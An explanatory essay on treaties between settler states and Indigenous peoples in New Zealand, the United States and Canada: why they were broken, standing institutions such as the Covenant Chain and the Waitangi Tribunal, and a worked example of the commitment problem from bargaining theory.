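# Treaties between unequal peoples and standing institutions for renegotiating them

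## What is a treaty between unequal peoples?

A treaty is a formal agreement between peoples who each accept that the other can make binding commitments. From the seventeenth century on, European empires, and later the states that grew out of their colonies, made hundreds of treaties with the Indigenous peoples whose land they wanted. The Indigenous parties are Native nations in the United States, First Nations in Canada and Māori in New Zealand. In Canada and New Zealand, both monarchies, the state signs as "the Crown". In all three countries the newcomers eventually became far more numerous and better armed than their treaty partners, though often they were neither when they signed.

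Tom Holm, in *Indian Treaties and Congresses*, traces the legal argument for the practice to Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at Salamanca. In the 1530s the Spanish emperor asked about the status of Native Americans. Vitoria answered that they were human, had governments and owned property, so Spain could not gain title to their land by discovery, or by conquest unless the war was just. A power that wanted the land had to buy it from its legitimate rulers. The other empires more or less followed this rule, in several places because Native forces were stronger and the colonists had little choice. Holm counts at least 367 treaties that the US Senate ratified before Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, over 150 more that it never ratified, and probably more than 200 from colonial times.

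Most of these treaties contain a cession, in which one people gives up land, usually for money, goods or protection. The rights it does not give up are called reserved rights. For example, a nation that cedes a forest may keep the right to hunt there. The nation already held that right before the treaty, so the buyer did not grant it.

A party abrogates a treaty promise when it ends or overrides the promise without the other party's consent. The Treaty of Medicine Lodge, which the Kiowas and Comanches signed with the United States in 1867, barred anyone from ceding any part of their reservation unless three-fourths of the adult men agreed. In the 1890s Congress began dividing the reservation into individual plots and selling the rest to outsiders. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued because three-fourths of the men had not agreed, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had the power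 to override the treaty.

Redress is anything given to make up for a broken promise, such as land, money, an apology or a share of authority. A settlement is a negotiated agreement that closes a set of past claims in return for redress. Redress can also come without a settlement, as when a court awards money for one wrong and leaves every other claim open. A state agrees to a settlement in order to end the claims included in it.

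Treaties also differ in how they provide for changing circumstances. The simplest have fixed terms, such as a set area of land in exchange for a set yearly payment, forever. The terms stay the same even if miners find silver under the land or inflation reduces the value of the payment. A treaty can keep its fixed terms and add an adjustment clause, which changes the amount due when a stated condition is met, without a new negotiation. For example, the yearly payment might rise when revenue from the ceded land passes a certain sum. The drafters then have to predict correctly what will change, and someone has to measure it.

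Or the parties can pair the terms with a standing institution, a permanent body or procedure that hears complaints under the agreement, oversees it or reopens its terms. This requires less foresight, but it depends on both sides continuing to take part. New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which calls itself a "standing commission of inquiry" into Māori claims against the Crown, is one example, although Parliament added it only in 1975, 135 years after the treaty. Canada's modern treaties, the comprehensive land claim agreements concluded since 1975, themselves provide for such bodies.

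### Strength at signing and strength later

The choice of design matters more because the parties' relative strength changed. Population is a crude measure of strength, since it leaves out guns, money and allies, but it is the one for which figures survive.

For New Zealand, Te Ara, the national online encyclopedia, gives a population series that starts in the year of the treaty. The United States has no series as good. According to C. Matthew Snipp's essay in Carter and Sutch's *American Indians*, this is because the federal government regarded Native nations as separate nations and made no more effort to collect figures on them than on other foreign countries. The census did not count Native people systematically until 1860 and paid them little attention until 1890. The US Census Bureau's historical table (2002), in *United States – Race and Hispanic Origin*, therefore starts in 1790 with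 3.9 million people and no Native count. The Native total for 1890 is 58,806 without the reservations and Indian Territory (most of today's Oklahoma) and 248,253 with them.

The closest match to the New Zealand series is the historian Peter Wood's, which covers one region over an earlier century. In Facing South's *On the Map* (1988), Wood divided the land south of the Ohio River, from Virginia to East Texas, into ten areas and searched military, commercial and church records for headcounts at 15-year intervals. He puts the margin of error at about 10 percent.

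| Place and year | Indigenous people | White settlers | Settlers per Indigenous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1840 | 80,000 | 2,000 | 0.03 |
| New Zealand, 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 | 1.1 |
| New Zealand, 1896 | 42,000 | 701,000 | 17 |
| American South, 1685 | 199,400 | 46,900 | 0.2 |
| American South, 1730 | 66,700 | 144,600 | 2.2 |
| American South, 1790 | 55,900 | 1,039,600 | 19 |
| United States, 1890 | 248,253 | 55,101,258 | 222 |

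The Southern rows leave out the Black population, most of it enslaved, which grew from 3,300 to 590,500 over the same period. The early New Zealand figures are also estimates. Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, estimate that the Māori population was between 70,000 and 90,000 in 1840 and around 60,000 in 1858. Despite this uncertainty, the direction of change is clear. In New Zealand, the number of newcomers rose from a fortieth of the Māori population to equal it in about twenty years, well within the lifetime of many who had signed the treaty.

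The population ratio changed both because migrants arrived and because Indigenous people died, at first mainly of diseases to which they had no immunity. Settlers needed land, and by 1860, according to Pool and Kukutai, 65 percent of New Zealand had passed out of Māori ownership. In any given region, child mortality among Māori rose sharply after the land was lost and took decades to fall again, so the bargain that let the settler population grow also helped to reduce the Māori population.

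But national population totals can mislead about a particular negotiation, because the United States could be the weaker party in one place and much the stronger a few hundred miles away. In 1790, on Wood's figures, nearly 18,000 Choctaws and Chickasaws lived in what is now Mississippi, beside fewer than 1,000 settlers and slaves. By that same year, some 80,000 newcomers had moved into Kentucky, Tennessee and West Virginia, a hunting ground with a few thousand Native residents at most.

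People on both sides saw the change coming or remembered it afterwards. The English preamble to the Treaty of Waitangi, which the NZ Herald reprints, gives as reasons for the treaty the "great number" of British subjects already in the country (about 2,000) and the speed of emigration. In 1694 the Onondaga speaker Sadakanahtie reminded the governor of New York that the alliance between their peoples dated from a time when the Christians "were but a small People". In an 1877 speech that Wood quotes in Cultural Survival's *The Visual Record*, the Sioux leader Sitting Bull described a race that was "small and feeble" when his people's fathers first met it and was now "great and overbearing".

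### One treaty, two texts

Even when they signed a treaty, the parties often had different agreements in mind. Holm observes that American officials focused on the final wording, while Native leaders, who came from societies that relied on ceremony and the spoken word, probably paid more attention to the speeches and rituals around it. If a negotiator gave an assurance aloud and the clerk left it out, only one side might consider it part of the treaty.

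In New Zealand the disagreement is visible in the treaty's texts, because the Māori version, te Tiriti o Waitangi, is not an exact translation of the English. The British government had told Captain William Hobson to obtain Māori consent before it set up any form of government. On 6 February 1840 Hobson and between 43 and 46 rangatira (chiefs) signed at Waitangi, in the Bay of Islands, and messengers then carried copies around the country. By the end of the year more than 500 Māori had signed, 13 of them women. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* records that only 39 signed a sheet in English; the rest put their names or marks to the Māori text.

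| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede sovereignty to the Queen. | The chiefs give the Queen kāwanatanga, the right of governance. |
| 2 | The Queen guarantees undisturbed possession of lands, forests and fisheries for as long as Māori wish to keep them. The Crown alone may buy land. | The Queen upholds tino rangatiratanga, full chiefly authority, over lands and taonga (treasured things). The chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices. |
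| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects. | Māori receive the same rights and duties as the people of England. |

The third article has caused the least trouble. In the first, the translators had no direct Māori equivalent for "sovereignty", so they used kāwanatanga, a word formed from "governor". Chiefs knew of governors from the New Testament, which describes Pontius Pilate as one, and from New South Wales. Article 1 does not use mana, the word for the full authority that chiefs themselves exercised over land and people. Article 2 widens the gap between the texts, because it protects property in English but authority in Māori. Somebody who read only the English would conclude that the chiefs had handed over political power and kept their land. In the Māori text, they seem to have let in a governor, mainly to manage the settlers, and gone on running their own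 affairs.

The clause on land sales is also ambiguous. "Pre-emption" in the English text gives the Crown a monopoly on buying, while the Māori text refers to sales at a price both sides accept.

People still dispute which reading should prevail. The Waitangi Tribunal found in 2014 that Māori never ceded sovereignty (1News, *Te Tiriti*, 2024). Sir Hugh Kawharu, a former Tribunal member, had earlier translated the Māori text back into English to show how its signers would have understood it. In his version, the Queen appoints only "an administrator" to negotiate with the people of New Zealand (Waitangi Tribunal, *Translation of the te reo Māori text*). Ned Fletcher, interviewed in E-Tangata's *There's no clash between te Tiriti and the Treaty*, thinks the English text can be read in a way that agrees with the Māori text. He found a dispatch in which the official James Busby proposed a British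 protectorate modelled on the Ionian Islands in Greece, and infers that Busby may have thought sovereignty compatible with tribal self-government. The idea that sovereignty must be absolute and indivisible entered New Zealand law later.

Fletcher's evidence concerns what British officials meant, and the Tribunal's finding concerns what the chiefs agreed to, so the two are less opposed than they look. In both accounts, Māori were to go on governing themselves. NZHistory cautions that in 1840 the discussion and the spoken explanation by Henry Williams, the missionary who translated the treaty, may have mattered more than the written text. This caution applies to both accounts.

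### A completed sale or a chain to polish

Quarrels over wording reflected a deeper disagreement about what an agreement is. In English property law, a sale is final. Once the buyer has paid and title has passed, the seller has no further claim, even if the land later proves to be worth a hundred times the price. A cession on fixed terms applies this idea from private deeds to dealings between peoples.

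The Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of five and later six nations whom the English called the Iroquois, understood treaties differently. Their alliance with the British colonies is called the Covenant Chain. Venables (2010) writes in *History of Relations with Our Brothers* that the word "chain" translates Iroquoian terms for linked arms, and that the first surviving record of the silver chain dates from 1677. Johnston stresses that the Covenant Chain treaties were diplomatic agreements to create an alliance and did not settle land claims. Venables quotes the Onondaga chief Irving Powless Jr., who explains that the chain is silver because rope tears and iron rusts. Silver lasts, he says, but it "needs attention", so the partners have a duty to polish the chain every time they meet.

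Polishing the chain meant holding a council. *Kaswentha* (Williams and Nelson 1995), a paper for Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, describes the procedure. The hosts gave thanks, then performed a condolence ceremony to clear the visitors' minds of grief before turning to business. Speakers confirmed important statements with wampum (strings or belts of shell beads). In 1694 Sadakanahtie retold the history of the league from the arrival of the first ship and handed over seven fathoms of wampum. He renewed the chain and promised help against any attacker, expecting the same in return. Between 1613 and 1842 the Haudenosaunee held more than four hundred negotiations with the Dutch, the French, the English and the United States.

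Williams and Nelson compare the individual treaties to stones along a river, marking the course of a relationship that continues between one treaty and the next. The University of Toronto's *The Covenant Chain* notes that many later treaties and land purchases counted as part of the alliance and were subject to its terms. So even if a colonial buyer regarded a deed as closed, his Haudenosaunee partners could bring it up at the next council.

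The Chain was a standing institution because it provided a regular procedure for airing grievances, though it had no staff or building, and it was far older than any tribunal. It did not prevent misunderstanding. In 1699 the governor of New York thought the alliance let him forbid the Haudenosaunee to exchange prisoners with French Canada, and they were indignant. It also could not compel anyone to attend. Williams and Nelson write that Europeans adopted Haudenosaunee procedure partly because they "were relatively weak". The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Covenant Chain* describes a breach that the British repaired shortly before the Seven Years' War, in which they wanted the Haudenosaunee as allies. The language of polishing the Chain continued into the 1820s, but Williams and Nelson write that Canada now disavows the relationship. The dates suggest that renewal was most dependable while the Europeans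 still needed the Haudenosaunee as allies.

### Main dates

- **1677:** The silver Covenant Chain first appears in surviving records, at a council in Albany, New York.
- **1764:** Britain and Indigenous nations of the Great Lakes reconfirm the Chain at Niagara.
- **1794:** The United States and the Haudenosaunee sign the Treaty of Canandaigua.
- **1840:** Māori chiefs and the British Crown sign the Treaty of Waitangi.
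- **1867:** The Kiowas and Comanches sign the Treaty of Medicine Lodge.
- **1871:** The US Congress ends treaty-making with Native nations.
- **1903:** The US Supreme Court, in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, confirms that Congress may override treaties with them.
- **1975:** New Zealand creates the Waitangi Tribunal. In Canada, Cree and Inuit negotiators sign the first modern treaty, the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement.
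- **1982:** Canada's new constitution protects treaty rights.
- **1985:** New Zealand's Parliament allows the Tribunal to investigate events back to 1840.
- **2026:** In October the Tribunal finds that the Crown breached treaty principles when it removed school boards' duty to give effect to te Tiriti.

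## Why did the United States break its treaties with Native nations?

The United States broke promises to Native nations both when it was weak and when it was strong. Its first treaty with a Native nation collapsed during the Revolutionary War, when the United States badly needed allies. A century later Congress was overriding treaties by ordinary statute, and in 1903 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the Native side had consented.

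### The Delaware treaty of 1778

In 1778 the Continental Army wanted to attack the British at Detroit, and its route crossed the country of the Delaware, who call themselves Lenape. Many warriors from other nations in the region had already joined the British. On 17 September, at Fort Pitt (now Pittsburgh), Andrew and Thomas Lewis signed a treaty for the United States, and the chiefs White Eyes, John Killbuck and Captain Pipe signed for the Delaware.

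Sterner's *The Treaty of Fort Pitt, 1778* (2018) describes the treaty's six articles. Both sides forgave past injuries and promised perpetual peace. The Delaware let American troops cross their land and agreed to supply warriors. In return, the Americans promised trade goods and a fort to protect Delaware families while the warriors were away. They also guaranteed Delaware territory for as long as the nation kept "the chain of friendship". The sixth article allowed for other friendly nations to join the Delaware in a new state, with the Delaware at its head and "a representation in Congress" (Milestone Documents, *Treaty of Fort Pitt*). This offer required the approval of Congress, which never gave it.

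The alliance lasted less than a year. White Eyes, who had argued for it among his people, died that autumn while scouting for an American column. Officers blamed smallpox, but George Morgan, the American agent to the Delaware, believed he was murdered. The trade goods never arrived, according to the State Department's *1778 Treaty of Fort Pitt*. The army built a fort too far north to protect the Delaware and abandoned it in 1779. Captain Pipe led a large faction west to fight the Americans. When a Delaware delegation asked Congress to respect its neutrality, Congress answered that no agreement bound the United States while any Delaware warriors were helping the British.

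Killbuck later went over the articles again and said they were "wrote down false". Some historians think the commissioners had told the chiefs that the treaty committed them to neutrality, when the text made them allies in a war. The chiefs had also seen a 900-man American army assembled for the march.

The United States was weak in 1778, so growing American strength cannot explain this failure. It needed the Delaware for only one campaign, and its interest in them faded when the campaign stalled. It also could not control its own citizens. In 1782 Pennsylvania militiamen massacred a community of peaceful Christian Delaware at Gnadenhutten, Ohio.

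### From purchase to removal

After independence, the federal government generally preferred buying land to seizing it. The Non-Intercourse Act of 1790 voided any purchase of Native land outside a public treaty, which also made the United States the only lawful buyer. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) attributes the policy partly to English legal tradition and partly to cost. The new government had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war provoked by a few squatters would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the squatters' settlements were worth. He thought sending troops against the squatters would be both cheaper and more just. Cost gave the government a reason to keep its treaties only while war remained expensive.

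The courts began to narrow Native rights before Congress did. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Native nations rightfully occupied their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased, because European discovery had given exclusive title to the discoverers. When Georgia passed laws to take over Cherokee territory, the Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to nullify them. Marshall ruled in 1831 that the Cherokees were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state, so the Court could not hear their suit. A year later, however, the Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

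The federal government removed the Cherokees despite the ruling. Congress had already passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which authorised the president to exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the eastern states, and for the first time provided money for the purpose. In 1835 a minority of the Cherokees, who were willing to leave, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which the government used to undo the guarantees in its older treaties. The Cherokee Nation protested that the new treaty was invalid. The government said it could not protect the Cherokees where they were, and the army marched them to what is now Oklahoma.

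### When did the terms turn?

For *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitised almost 600 treaties and other agreements from 1784 to 1911 and used their wording to find out when the United States began to drive harder bargains. Carlos and colleagues give the number as 595 and note that it includes statutes, executive actions, and treaties that Congress rejected.

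Spirling used a computer to measure how similar the documents' language was. He then used principal components analysis, a statistical technique, to find the dimension along which they differed most. The technique does not label this dimension, so he interpreted it using treaties that historians already regarded as typical and the words associated with each end. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" marked one end, and words such as "relinquish" and "reservation" marked the other, which he called "harsh". A document scores as harsh if its language resembles that of documents in which Native nations gave up land and resources.

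The average agreement between the United States and Native nations became harsher over the nineteenth century. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, dates the crucial change to the 1820s, when the United States was growing stronger and many Native nations weaker. Congress's decision to take treaty-making away from the president in 1871 made little difference. Spirling concludes that institutional arrangements matter little to the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

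The dating is more convincing than the general conclusion. The reform of 1871 only changed which American politicians approved a deal, so it is weak evidence of what an institution outside the stronger party's control could do. The scores also measure how harsh each document's terms were, not whether anyone kept the promises in it, so a mild treaty that the government ignored would still count as mild.

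### The end of treaty-making in 1871

The House of Representatives had long resented treaties because the president and the Senate agreed on the terms and the House then had to fund them. In 1871 Congress used a rider to an appropriations bill to end recognition of any Native nation as an independent power "with whom the United States may contract by treaty", but it left existing treaties in force. American Indian magazine's *1871* puts their number at about 368, all from 1778 to 1868.

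The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *American Indian Treaties Portal* (2025) gives a slightly different count of 375 treaties recognised by the State Department. Sources also disagree on whether the Delaware treaty belongs on the list. DocsTeach's *Treaty with the Delawares*, a National Archives teaching page, states that Congress never ratified it, but the Archives' own Treaties Explorer files it as "Ratified Indian Treaty 8".

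Land-hungry settlers and railway companies wanted treaty-making to end, as did many reformers, who thought it was a sham. Ely Parker, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs and a Tonawanda Seneca, argued that a treaty requires two sovereign powers, each with "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance". His argument implies that a people loses its standing to make treaties once it can no longer enforce them. Representative Aaron Sargent of California said that the country might have made treaties with the great confederacies of eighty or a hundred years earlier, but that "the whole thing is changed". Congress consulted no Native leader about the measure to end treaty-making. Senator Eugene Casserly, also of California, warned that it was "the first step in a great scheme of spoliation".

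Legal historians tend to play down the importance of 1871, since the government went on negotiating agreements and sent them to both houses of Congress. American Indian magazine objects that this overlooks the attack on Native nationhood that lay behind the 1871 law and also led to the break-up of tribal land. The two positions are compatible. Spirling's evidence shows that the terms of new agreements had worsened long before 1871, but the law changed the standing of the Native party, and Congress grew used to settling Native affairs by statute.

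### The Black Hills

The Treaty of Fort Laramie, signed in 1868, ended a war over a road through the hunting grounds of the Lakotas, the western Sioux. Its written terms were good for the Lakotas. The text, in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Sioux*, sets apart a reservation for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The reservation covered some 25 million acres, including all of today's South Dakota west of the Missouri River. Apart from officials on government business, no outsider could settle on it or cross it without permission. The United States also recognised a large area to the west as unceded territory, and promised to abandon its forts there and close the road. Article 12 made any later cession of the reservation void unless three-fourths of the adult men signed it.

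Two other terms proved important. The Lakotas kept the right to hunt on certain land outside the reservation as long as buffalo ranged there "in such numbers as to justify the chase". Everyone over the age of four who settled on the reservation would receive a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day, but only for four years.

The hunting right was a kind of adjustment clause, and the United States could help bring about the condition that ended it. Crepelle's *Reservations and Federal Power* describes how the army protected private buffalo hunters and supplied them with bullets. General Philip Sheridan praised the hunters for "destroying the Indians' commissary". They already had a strong financial incentive, because a new tanning method developed in 1871 had raised the price of hides. As the herds disappeared, the Lakotas came to depend on rations that the government had promised only for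 a short time.

In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills, inside the Sioux reservation, and prospectors followed. Quimbee's *United States v. Sioux Nation*, a summary of the later lawsuit, says that the army at first kept them out. The government then decided it wanted the hills, but its first attempt to negotiate for them failed. In 1876 Congress denied the Sioux further rations unless they gave up the hills.

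Crepelle describes these as rations that the treaty guaranteed. But the wording of Article 10 suggests that most of the people concerned were no longer entitled to them, since the four years had run out for anyone who had settled by 1872. The United States was probably free to stop feeding them, but it still needed their consent to take the land, and it used the end of the ration promise to get around that requirement.

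Federal commissioners then took an agreement to the chiefs and leading men, bypassing the wider vote that Article 12 required. The Sioux would give up the hills and their hunting rights outside the reservation in exchange for rations for as long as they needed them. Only about 10 percent of the adult men signed. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains*, they signed under military duress. Congress enacted the agreement anyway on 28 February 1877. It removed about 7.5 million acres from the reservation, according to the Supreme Court's summary in a 1977 case, which FindLaw reprints.

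The Sioux regarded the Act as a breach from the start, but for decades Congress gave them no way to sue. The Supreme Court did not uphold an award of money for the hills until 1980.

### Medicine Lodge and *Lone Wolf*

The Treaty of Medicine Lodge gave the Kiowas and Comanches the same protection, and in their case the government at least claimed to have met the three-fourths requirement. On 6 October 1892, three federal commissioners obtained 456 signatures from men of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes that shared the reservation. Under the agreement, individual members would receive their own plots, and the United States would buy some two million acres for about two million dollars.

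According to the opinion on FindLaw, the government's agent certified that the three tribes had 562 adult men, which meant that 81 percent had signed. The tribes maintained that there were too few signatures, which would be true if they had more than 608 adult men. They also complained that the commissioners had deceived them about the terms. Congress did not act until 1900, and it then amended the agreement without asking the tribes to approve the changes.

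Lone Wolf's suit named the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Hitchcock. Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *American Constitutionalism*, reprint the main passages of Justice Edward White's opinion for the Supreme Court. He reasoned in five steps:

1. Earlier decisions had called the Native right to occupy land "sacred", but those cases set Native nations against states or private persons. None of them concerned the power of Congress.
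2. Congress had exercised "plenary authority" over the affairs of Native nations from the beginning. This authority was political, so the courts could not control it.
3. A treaty placed Congress under a moral obligation to act in good faith. It did not limit what Congress could lawfully do, because Congress may pass laws that conflict with treaties, including those with foreign countries.
4. Congress could therefore abrogate a treaty with a Native nation. White presumed that it would do so only when circumstances justified it, in the interest of the country and of the Native people themselves.
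5. The alleged fraud, the disputed count and the unapproved amendments were therefore matters for Congress alone. The Court had to presume "perfect good faith" and could not examine motives. If the law had injured the tribes, they should ask Congress for relief.

The opinion also relied on the weakness of Native nations. A Teaching History article, *Lone Wolf v Hitchcock*, quotes a passage stating that the government had a duty to protect them because of their helplessness, which was "so largely due to" its own dealings with them, and that this duty gave it power over them.

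The third step is ordinary American law, but the comparison with foreign countries overlooks that a foreign government can retaliate when Congress overrides its treaty. By 1903 the Kiowas could not retaliate and had turned to the courts instead. The second step is historically doubtful, since the United States had spent almost a century bargaining for consent and the Court itself had upheld Cherokee autonomy against Georgia in 1832. The last step makes the presumption of good faith impossible to rebut, because no court may consider evidence against it. Even if the Kiowas had proved that the commissioners lied, their only remedy would have been to appeal to Congress, which had passed the law.

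More than 50,000 settlers moved onto the land, for which the tribes were to receive about a dollar an acre. The three-fourths clause of the Fort Laramie treaty also covered the Rosebud reservation, and Congress knew of the decision when it passed the first of several acts opening parts of that reservation in 1904. Plenary power is still part of American law.

### Land lost under allotment

The division of the Kiowa reservation was part of a national policy called allotment. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the government split land that a Native nation held in common into private plots, often of 160 acres, and open the "surplus" to settlers. Native families also later lost much of their allotted land through sales, debts and unpaid taxes.

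By the most commonly cited figures, Native nations and their members held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. They lost some 90 million acres, nearly two-thirds of the total and almost the area of Montana. Treaties covered many of the reservations, though not all of the land, and allotment applied to those reservations too.

### Promises that held

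Treaties between the United States and Native nations contained many promises, and not all of them failed, so the common claim that the United States broke every treaty is too simple. The land cessions held almost everywhere, because the United States took possession and had no reason to give the land back. Even under the Fort Laramie treaty, the army abandoned its forts in 1868 and closed the road, as it had agreed.

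Some promises to Native nations have lasted much longer. In the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States promised to spend $4,500 a year on goods for the Haudenosaunee, and it still sends them cloth. The sum has stayed the same, so inflation has wiped out most of its value. The same treaty guaranteed the land of the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, but in the 1960s the government flooded about 10,000 acres of it behind the Kinzua Dam.

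Most Native communities in Michigan avoided removal by refusing when officials pressed them to go west in the 1830s. Carlos and colleagues report that only 651 of about 8,000 people left. By 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from their treaty payments. They were probably able to stay because settlers wanted Michigan less than they wanted Georgia, where the soil and climate were better and prospectors had found gold on Cherokee land.

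Courts sometimes enforced Native rights too. In 1883, in *Ex parte Crow Dog*, the Supreme Court ruled that the United States could not try a Lakota man for killing another Lakota on the reservation, because neither the Sioux treaty nor any statute gave it that power. Congress reversed the result by statute in 1885. A more durable protection is the rule that judges read a treaty as its Native signers would have understood it. According to *Indian Canon Originalism*, a Harvard Law Review note, the Court first announced this rule in 1832. The rule still matters because the old treaties remain valid law wherever Congress has not overridden them.

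These cases are too few to show how often the United States kept its word. In each one, keeping the promise required little of the government, or few outsiders wanted what the promise protected.

### Four causes

Settlers were the reason for most breaches. Carlos and colleagues examined 1,855 present-day counties where a Native nation first ceded land between 1790 and 1871. A cession became more likely when even a few settlers lived in a neighbouring county. This held when they compared counties that had similar numbers of settlers themselves.

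| Decade | Counties with a first cession by its end | Average settlers per square mile at its start |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.1 |
| 1810s | 34% | 1.0 |
| 1820s | 50% | 2.2 |
| 1830s | 65% | 3.9 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10.2 |
| 1860s | 92% | 15.7 |

Half the counties had seen a cession by 1830, though they were still thinly settled. Settlers may also have moved towards places where they expected land to open, which would explain some of the pattern. Pressure from buyers does not by itself break a contract. Carlos and colleagues point out that if Native title had been secure, more settlers nearby could have raised the price of the land and strengthened the sellers' position. Instead, the terms became worse for them by Spirling's measure.

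Native nations' title to their land was insecure partly because the government did not restrain its citizens, and at first it often could not. Crepelle recounts in *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* that in the 1780s George Washington, fearing a war, had General Josiah Harmar evict settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept coming. A law of 1807 allowed the army to remove squatters, but officials rarely used it.

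As squatters grew in number, they gained political influence, and Congress began to reward them. From 1830 a series of general preemption acts let them buy, at the minimum price, the land they had occupied, and the Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers free land. That year Congress also granted land to a transcontinental railway along a route that crossed Native territory, and promised to extinguish Native title there "as rapidly as may be".

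It can be hard to tell whether the United States was unable to keep its treaties or unwilling to. In 1851 federal commissioners signed 18 treaties in California, under which more than a hundred Native nations would cede about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected all 18, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the reservations contained gold and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". He may have been right about the army, but he also represented voters who wanted the gold.

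Native nations also had no neutral judge. Under the Fort Laramie treaty, a federal agent took evidence on complaints about injuries to people or property, and the Commissioner of Indian Affairs decided them, subject to revision by the Secretary of the Interior. The decision bound both parties, although all three officials worked for the United States. The federal courts were more independent, but *Lone Wolf* closed them to complaints against Congress. Even an independent court might not have been enough, since the Cherokees lost their country within a few years of winning the legal point in *Worcester*.

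Finally, breaking a treaty became less risky for the United States. Crepelle emphasises the Civil War, which left the country with a standing army, better guns and railways to supply it. These help to explain why Congress felt able to stop making treaties in 1871, but they came too late to explain a change in the 1820s. A better explanation for that change is the shift in the balance of population towards the settlers, which the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's encyclopedia dates to the years after 1812. Britain had also stopped being much use to Native nations as an ally against the United States.

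What the United States stood to lose by breaking a treaty explains when it could do so, but demand for land better explains which treaties it broke. The Lakotas were already heavily outnumbered in 1868, but they kept the Black Hills until somebody found gold there. A treaty could survive for years after its Native signers had lost the power to enforce it, if nobody powerful wanted what it protected. No one could know in advance how long that lack of interest would last, which is one form of the commitment problem.

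## Why is it hard to keep a bargain with a side that is growing stronger?

Fighting wastes part of what two sides are fighting over, so there should be some division that both would prefer to a fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that they can see a good bargain but have no reason to believe the other side will keep it. This commitment problem is severe when one side expects to become much stronger.

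A bargain with a growing side can be hard to keep even if that side is neither greedy nor dishonest. In Fearon's model, both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly. They also know that the growing side will soon be able to insist on better terms and that nobody will be able to stop it. The declining side may attack first because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not because it expects an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

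Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. The mechanism requires two sides dividing a stream of benefits over time, each able to secure a share by force. Using force must destroy some of the benefits, the balance of strength must shift, and neither side can bind itself in advance. One reason Powell gives that a side may be unable to bind itself is "the inability of one Congress to bind another", which is the difficulty *Lone Wolf* left Native nations facing.

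### A worked example

Suppose two peoples share a resource that yields 1 a year forever. Each year's delay reduces the value of income by a tenth, so the resource is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A fight permanently destroys a fifth of the yield, and the winner takes the rest, worth 8. The table lists Powell's symbols, with the growing side as side 1 and the declining side as side 2.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
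|---|---|---|
| t | The year | 0 is today |
| δ | Discount factor, the value today of 1 received next year | 0.9 |
| B | Value of the whole yield for ever, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| d | Fraction of the yield that a fight destroys | 0.2 |
| pₜ | The growing side's chance of winning a fight in year t | 0.3 today, 0.7 from next year |
| M₁(t) | What the growing side can expect from fighting in year t, pₜ(1 − d)B | 2.4 today, 5.6 from next year |
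| M₂(t) | What the declining side can expect from fighting in year t, (1 − pₜ)(1 − d)B | 5.6 today, 2.4 from next year |

If the declining side fights now, it can expect 5.6. If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the entire yield, 1. From next year the growing side is stronger. In Fearon's version, the growing side sets the terms every year and offers just enough to avoid a fight, which from next year is worth 2.4 in total to the declining side. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, less than the 5.6 from fighting now, so the declining side fights.

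Both sides lose by this. A permanent division that gave the declining side 66 percent of the yield would leave it with 6.6 instead of 5.6, and the growing side with 3.4 instead of 2.4. But next year the growing side could do better by breaking the agreement.

Powell's calculation is kinder to the declining side. He supposes that the growing side might concede everything except what it could win by fighting, since no one would believe a promise to accept less than that. It could then credibly promise 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 from next year, and waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96. This is still less than 5.6. Powell rearranges the comparison into a general condition for a breakdown:

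δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Bargaining breaks down when the growing side's gain in strength over the year is greater than what a fight would waste. Here the gain is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the waste is 10 − 8 = 2, so bargaining fails.

### How large must the penalty for breach be?

Now suppose there is a body that can punish a breach. The two sides agree to give the declining side 56 percent of each year's yield and the growing side 44 percent. The declining side's share is worth 5.6, as much as fighting now, so it has no reason to fight, and a slightly larger share would make it prefer peace. The growing side's share is worth 4.4, but from next year that side could expect 5.6 from fighting. If the body's penalty for a breach is at least 1.2, the agreement holds.

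A penalty of 1.2 is equivalent to losing 0.12 a year forever. The body therefore only has to ensure that the growing side would be worse off breaking the bargain than keeping it, perhaps through lost trade or an award of damages that the growing side cannot avoid. It can do this without being able to defeat the growing side.

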